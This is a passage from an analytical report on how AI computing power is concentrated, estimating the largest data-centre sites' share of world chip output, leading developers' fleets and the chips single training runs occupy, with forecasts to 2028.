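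By contrast, Horinger's capacity equals 15% of Huawei's own 2025 output, which the sales table puts at about 528,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. At the sales table's values per chip, those shipments equal about 552,000 H100e, which also gives 15%. This agreement adds little support for the figure, because Epoch AI's Huawei figures rely partly on SemiAnalysis's work.

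The 15% share is probably too high for August 2026, because Huawei's output was probably growing. If Huawei sold chips twice as fast in the first half of 2026 as in 2025, its trailing output was about 792,000 H100e and Horinger's share was 10%. But if Huawei made only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, as the US Commerce Department estimated, Horinger would equal more than half of that year's output.

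Horinger's capacity is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the buildings could hold and multiplies that number by 76%, the reported proportion of server racks in use in the area. On 6 November it lowered its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and its estimate for Wuhu, another Huawei site, from 97,000 to 53,000. Before those revisions, Wuhu appeared to be the larger of the two.

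Huawei therefore seems to have put 10–15% of a year's output at one site. That is more than the share of Nvidia's output at Colossus 2, but far less than the half of all Trainium2s that Amazon put at New Carlisle. Huawei has no site near the record mainly because its chips have too little total capacity, rather than because they are spread over too many sites. If every chip it sold in 2025 were in one place, that site would have only about 36% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

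Huawei's chips do less computing per watt, so Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 5.5% of its computing capacity. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors, also limits Huawei's output. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

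Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data. That would have made it the world's largest site in late 2024, but in January 2026 it was only 0.9% of trailing output. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in February 2028. If it does, Horinger's share of world output will fall by about half.

### The best estimate for each period

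The estimate of the largest site's share at the end of 2023, 3% of trailing output, is little more than an informed guess. The evidence fits any share between 1.7% and 5.9%, so it is impossible to tell whether the share rose or fell in the following year.

From September 2024 to the end of 2025, the share was between about 2% and 4%, and most often close to 3%. This is the most reliable part of the series, because Colossus 1's owner disclosed how many chips it had and the sales estimates for most of the period are based on company accounts. The changes within the period are much less certain, since most are no larger than the errors in the estimates.

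From spring 2026 onwards, the share was probably between 4% and 6%. The main uncertainty is output, because the sales totals for 2026 are projections. The late-November estimate of 5.7% assumes that output grew 2.5-fold a year after 2025. The share would be 6.1% with 2.0-fold growth and 5.1% with 3.3-fold growth. An error in the size of Colossus 2 could change the share more. If the site were 30% smaller than estimated, its share would be 4.0%, no higher than several shares from 2025.

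A rise in the largest site's share between 2025 and 2026 therefore seems likely, with a probability of perhaps 80–90%. A doubling is possible but less likely. A large fall would require big errors in the same direction at several sites. The evidence that this rise is part of a long-term trend is much weaker, because it depends heavily on Colossus 2.

### The outlook to mid-2028

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to its earlier trend after that, with QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa reaching 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana reaching 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI has since raised its figures for Colossus 2, lowered those for QTS Cedar Rapids and moved its projections for Hyperion to later dates. It now projects that Hyperion will have 2.8 million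 H100e at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later.

Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* now projects 510,000 H100e at the end of 2026, when the first three buildings should open, and 2.25 million in November 2027, when four more should follow. The June forecast had 990,000 H100e running there by mid-November 2026. In October satellite images, the first three buildings looked complete from the outside, but the many cars and trucks beside them suggested that workers were still preparing them for use.

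Most of the cut came from changed assumptions about the chips. Epoch AI had assumed 325,400 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and now assumes 196,800, along with 202,000 B300s in the first buildings. The projected capacity per Rubin chip also seems to have fallen, from about 11 to 9 H100e. A lower value for Rubin would reduce the world's future output as well, so the site's share would fall by less than its capacity. Replacing Rubin chips with B300s at one site has no matching effect on world output.

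The next table compares the two sets of forecasts, assuming output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The current forecast includes Epoch AI's projection of 1.82 million H100e at Colossus 2 in February 2027. It also includes 2.0 million at Google's Goodnight site in October, a figure from the June data. The last row is Fairwater Wisconsin, for which Epoch AI projects 4.53 million.

| Date | Trailing output (million H100e) | Largest site, June forecast (million H100e) | Share | Largest site, current forecast (million H100e) | Share |
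|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 32.5 | 1.11 | 3.4% | 1.48 | 4.5% |
| 1 April 2027 | 40.8 | 1.11 | 2.7% | 1.82 | 4.5% |
| 1 July 2027 | 51.3 | 1.11 | 2.2% | 1.82 | 3.6% |
| 1 October 2027 | 64.5 | 2.0 | 3.1% | 2.0 | 3.1% |
| 15 November 2027 | 64.5 | 3.5 | 5.4% | 2.25 | 3.5% |
| 1 January 2028 | 81.1 | 3.7 | 4.6% | 2.25 | 2.8% |
| 1 April 2028 | 101.9 | 3.7 | 3.6% | 2.25 | 2.2% |
| Mid-May 2028 | 101.9 | | | 4.53 | 4.4% |

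In both forecasts, the largest site's share falls by more than half and then recovers. The low point comes later in the current forecast, in April 2028, and the recovery depends almost entirely on Fairwater Wisconsin. Between late November 2026 and May 2028, the record for the largest site would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, more slowly than chip output.

The drop in early 2028 may be less sharp than the table suggests. Epoch AI's schedule has nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin opening at about the same time, but Microsoft could well open some earlier and others later. Epoch AI also says the forecasts include only sites already under construction. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months to reach 1 GW, so an equally fast project started in early 2027 could have a very large site running by mid-2028.

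Each three months of delay would cut a site's share by about a fifth. If Fairwater Wisconsin opened in November 2028 instead of May, its share would be 2.8% instead of 4.4%. A delay that long would be unsurprising, since the expected date has already slipped by eight months.

Faster growth in output would have a similar effect. If output grew 3.3-fold a year from now on, the largest site's share would be 2.9% when QTS Cedar Rapids was complete and 3.2% when Fairwater Wisconsin was. If it grew 2.0-fold a year, those shares would be 4.1% and 5.8%, and the share in May 2028 would be about the same as in late November 2026.

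SpaceXAI could prevent the fall in 2027 by expanding Colossus 2 faster than Epoch AI expects. Keeping the share at 5.7% until October 2027 would take about 3.7 million H100e, twice the projected size. The 1.21 million chips that Musk has promised by the end of 2026 would supply about 3.1 million H100e, but at the site's current efficiency they would need about 2.6 GW of IT power, more than double what the site has now.

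## How a site's share relates to a company's fleet and to one training run

The largest site's share is a poor guide to how much computing power one company has or one training run uses. At the end of 2025, the largest known site had 2.8% of the world's working AI computing capacity. OpenAI used about 10.5% across all its sites, while a training run at the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have occupied 0.1–0.3%.

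A company's fleet is usually compared with all the chips working in the world, while a site's trailing share compares its chips with one year's output. A training run occupies its chips for only a few weeks or months.

The next table shows the site, the company's fleet and the training run as shares of two totals for 31 December 2025. The first is the computing capacity in operation, about 16.5 million H100e assuming a three-month deployment lag. The second is trailing output, which was 11.56 million H100e.

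| Level | Example | H100e | Share of working chips | Share of trailing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet a company owns | Google | 3,420,000 | 20.7% | 29.6% |
| Fleet a developer uses | OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Site | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Run | 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 22,000 | 0.13% | 0.19% |

Either column works, but mixing them causes errors. Comparing New Carlisle's 4.1% with Google's 20.7% would suggest that the site was a fifth the size of Google's fleet, when it was about a seventh.

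### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how long chips took to install. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e were about 11% of the working total if installation took one quarter, and about 14% if it took two. Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100e, and the five largest developers together had less than half of the total.

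In September, Epoch AI published fuller estimates. The next table compares them with the largest cluster or site linked to each developer at the time. Capacities are in thousands of H100e.

| Developer | Fleet | 90% interval | Share of working chips | Largest cluster or site | Its size relative to the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 10.5% | Abilene, 255 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 9.6% | unclear | |
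| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 7.2% | New Carlisle, 471 | 40% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 6.0% | Llama 4 cluster, 129 | 13% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 3.7% | Colossus 2, 278 | 45% |
| All five | 6,127 | | 37% | | |

With a two-quarter lag, the five would still have under half of the world's working stock, about 45%. The lag would cut that stock to about 12.6 million H100e, but it would also reduce the working fleets of Google and Meta.

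OpenAI's fleet is the best documented because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling in each period. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 GW includes cooling. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, and it would mean the fleet was only a little over 1 million H100e.

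The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence: a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

The main difficulty with Google and Meta is estimating how much of each company's fleet goes to its AI lab. Meta's lab, for example, could have had between a third and four-fifths of the company's working chips.

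Epoch AI's estimates for a year earlier add up to 1.47 million H100e, or about 29% of the chips working at the time. The five developers' combined share rose by about a quarter in 2025. OpenAI's share rose from 7.8% to 10.5%.

### Google's fleet

Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, but it has seldom had the largest known site. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of all the capacity sold. TPUs made up about 3.7 million of this and Nvidia chips 1.2 million. About 3.4 million H100e were probably in operation, seven times the capacity of New Carlisle.

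Google's chips must therefore be spread over many sites. If none was larger than New Carlisle, Google needed at least eight to hold 3.4 million H100e. Its only entry in the list of record holders is Papillion, in August 2024. Epoch AI could have missed a larger Google site, but even one twice as large as New Carlisle would have held less than 30% of Google's working capacity.

A shortage of electricity may be one reason for the spread. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) calls power Google's main bottleneck and reports that the company often takes up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre supplier. Google trained Gemini 3, one of the best models of late 2025, entirely on TPUs, even though it had no record-sized site.

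Google's AI lab, DeepMind, shares the company's fleet with search, advertising, other Google products and outside customers. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used about 35% of that half, mostly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. This adds up to 46% of the fleet, with a range of 32% to 67%.

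Anthropic, one of those customers, agreed in 2025 to take a million TPU v7 chips. Patel and colleagues report that it will rent 600,000 of them through Google Cloud. The rented chips equal 1.4 million H100e, almost as much as DeepMind's whole estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Broadcom will sell the other 400,000 directly to Anthropic, so Google will never own those chips, although it designed them. Epoch AI assigned all TPUs to Google in its ownership estimates for 2025 and plans to revisit this as the direct sales begin.

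### How much of a site one run needs

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic disclosed an upper bound in December 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some took considerably less.

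The limit covers both stages of training. A model first learns from text in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed its figure includes reinforcement learning.

The number of chips such a run occupies also depends on its length and on utilisation, the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves:

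H100e occupied = operations ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation × length in seconds)

Patel and colleagues give 30% as a good rule of thumb for utilisation in training. At that rate, each H100e completes about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, which is about how long GPT-4's training run lasted. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations therefore occupies about 22,000 H100e.

The next table varies the training run's length and numerical precision. At the same utilisation, a 16-bit run needs twice as many chips as an 8-bit one. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

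| Operations | Arithmetic | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8-bit | 32,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 16-bit | 65,000 | 43,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 8-bit | 162,000 | 108,000 | 54,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 16-bit | 325,000 | 217,000 | 108,000 |

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would have used 5% to 9% of New Carlisle at the end of 2025. The whole site could do it in four to eight days if the job ran as efficiently on that many chips. In a comment on backslashN's post, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing. Nesov had guessed 50,000 before the disclosure.

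Anthropic's largest models may have needed more, since the company said only that "most" were below the limit. Nesov considers the possibility that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A 90-day training run of that size would use 130,000 H100e, or 28% of New Carlisle.

Training Grok 4 probably used a much larger share of its site, Colossus 1. The site had 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2025, so a 90-day run in 8-bit arithmetic would have used about half of it. In 16-bit arithmetic, a 90-day run would have needed slightly more than the whole site, so the run would have had to last longer or use the chips more efficiently.

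The small size of most Claude runs matters for proposed agreements to control AI by monitoring large clusters. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for these agreements, because clusters too small to attract monitoring may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. Better algorithms lower that amount, but Nesov thinks a model like Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the methods that became available in 2026. Huawei's Horinger site, with 0.4% of the world's trailing output, has enough rated capacity for two to four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

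### What the other chips do

Most of a developer's chips are not training its next model at any moment. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. If that was still true in 2025, the final training runs for several models together used less than a quarter of the fleet, or under 440,000 H100e.

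Experiments use so much compute because researchers test many ideas before they commit to a large run. Epoch AI says that a developer with a million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The formula above gives just over a hundred, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

How chips are used differs between companies and sites. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 were for research and training, yet most of the chips at New Carlisle were serving users that autumn. At the Colossus sites, other tenants now take a large part of the capacity.

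A company may not use all of a training cluster for one model. Meta's Llama 4 cluster had 129,000 H100s, but Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025, on 32,000. Meta's engineers also described a Llama 4 job on about 100,000 GPUs, which may have been for a different model or for a stage of training that Meta left out of its description of Behemoth.

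The share used by single training runs has therefore changed differently from the largest site's share. The next table uses trailing output at about the time of each run, except for GPT-4, for which only calendar-year output is available. The figures for Grok 4 and Claude assume 90-day runs at 30% utilisation, and Grok 4 is capped at the size of its site.

| Run | Period | H100e | Share of yearly output |
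|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 7,900 | 2.1–2.8% |
| Llama 3, largest version | early 2024 | 16,000 | 1.2% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | early 2025 | 32,000 | 0.6% |
| Grok 4 | first half of 2025 | 108,000–200,000 | 2.0–3.8% |
| Claude model at Anthropic's limit | late 2025 | 22,000–43,000 | 0.2–0.4% |

These runs were not all the largest of their time, so the table can't establish a trend. It does show that the leading developers have trained competitive models with very different shares of the world's chips. The two Meta entries are the best supported because Meta disclosed the number of chips.

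### How long developers can outgrow the chip supply

If the largest site grows faster than chip output, its share of that output rises. At the 3.3-fold rate of the recent records, the share would rise from 5% to 20% in five years and to 50% in a little over eight.

A company's fleet has less room than a single site to outgrow the industry, because it starts with a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Josh You argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry for only a few more years. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The two companies could keep up that pace by taking chips that would otherwise go to others, but once they use most of the world's chips, their growth will depend on how fast total production rises.

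In Josh You's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow 33% faster than the total, for example fourfold a year instead of threefold. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

The cost would make it hard for production to catch up. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so quadrupling the capacity added each year would require spending to triple annually. After two years, spending would reach nearly 10% of world output. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But if spending stayed constant, progress need not stop suddenly, since more chips would still be added every year and chips would keep improving.

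### Testing the five-year illustration

The growth rates assumed in the illustration also determine what is left for the rest of the industry. The next table shows the fourfold and threefold case.

| Year | The two developers' share at the end of the year | Growth in everyone else's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
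| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

The first three years look plausible, because everyone else could still more than double their computing power each year. The fifth year looks much less plausible, because Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, all Chinese companies and every other user would together have 16% of the world's computing power, a smaller share than Google alone owns today. Google would have to rent out most of its fleet or stop trying to keep up. A sixth year is impossible, because the two developers would need more than 100% of the world's computing power. Their growth would probably slow well before they reached 80%.

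The starting share of 20% is a little high. The September estimates put the two companies' share at 17.7% at the end of 2025, and starting from that figure would delay each step by about five months.

The assumed growth rate may be too low. By the same estimates, the two companies' share was 12.0% at the end of 2024, so it grew by almost half in 2025 rather than by a third. Much of that growth came from Anthropic, whose fleet appears to have grown nearly sixfold. But Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 fleet from spending and its 2025 fleet from power, so part of the increase could be due to the change of method.

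Spending gives an early indication for 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If each company's fleet grows as fast as its spending, Anthropic and OpenAI will together have about 10 million H100e at the end of 2026. That would be 24% of the roughly 42 million then working, so their combined share would have grown by a third, as in the illustration.

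The fleets could grow faster than spending because newer chips do more per dollar, or more slowly if prices rise. Anthropic's $9.9 billion third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same computing under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report by 钛媒体. But some analysts expect each company to have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. If the added power supports as much computing per megawatt as Abilene's does, the two would have about 12.5 million H100e, or 29%.

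Whether they can continue depends largely on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That is fast enough to pay for a growing share of the world's chips. But Anthropic's computing bill rose from 48% of its revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, and it can't keep rising faster than revenue for long without new investment. Many of the remaining chips are also committed under long-term contracts.

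AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* assumed less concentration in the near term. It expected the world to have 100 million H100e by December 2027, with the two or three largest developers holding 15–20% each. The 100 million figure still looks about right, since sales growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the working total to about 107 million. To reach 15–20% by then, OpenAI would need to increase its share by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. In 2025, its share grew by a factor of slightly under 1.4.

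Single training runs have more room to grow than fleets, because a developer can move chips to a run from other work without buying more. A 16-bit run could be 19 times as large as one of 10²⁶ operations before it filled New Carlisle at its November 2026 size. The computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although the data is sparse after early 2025. At that rate, runs would grow from 10²⁶ operations to a size that fills the site in about two years.

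Nesov expects something close to this, but much sooner. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which would occupy about 650,000 H100e for 90 days. That is nearly 80% of New Carlisle, or 2% of the world's projected trailing output.

Once a run fills the largest site, a developer can enlarge it only by letting it run longer, linking several sites or building a bigger one. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and that growth relied only on bigger sites, the largest site's share would have to rise 1.8-fold a year, from 5% to 50% in about four years. Developers may not need that growth, because better algorithms let them improve models without larger runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent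 gain in capability to better algorithms.
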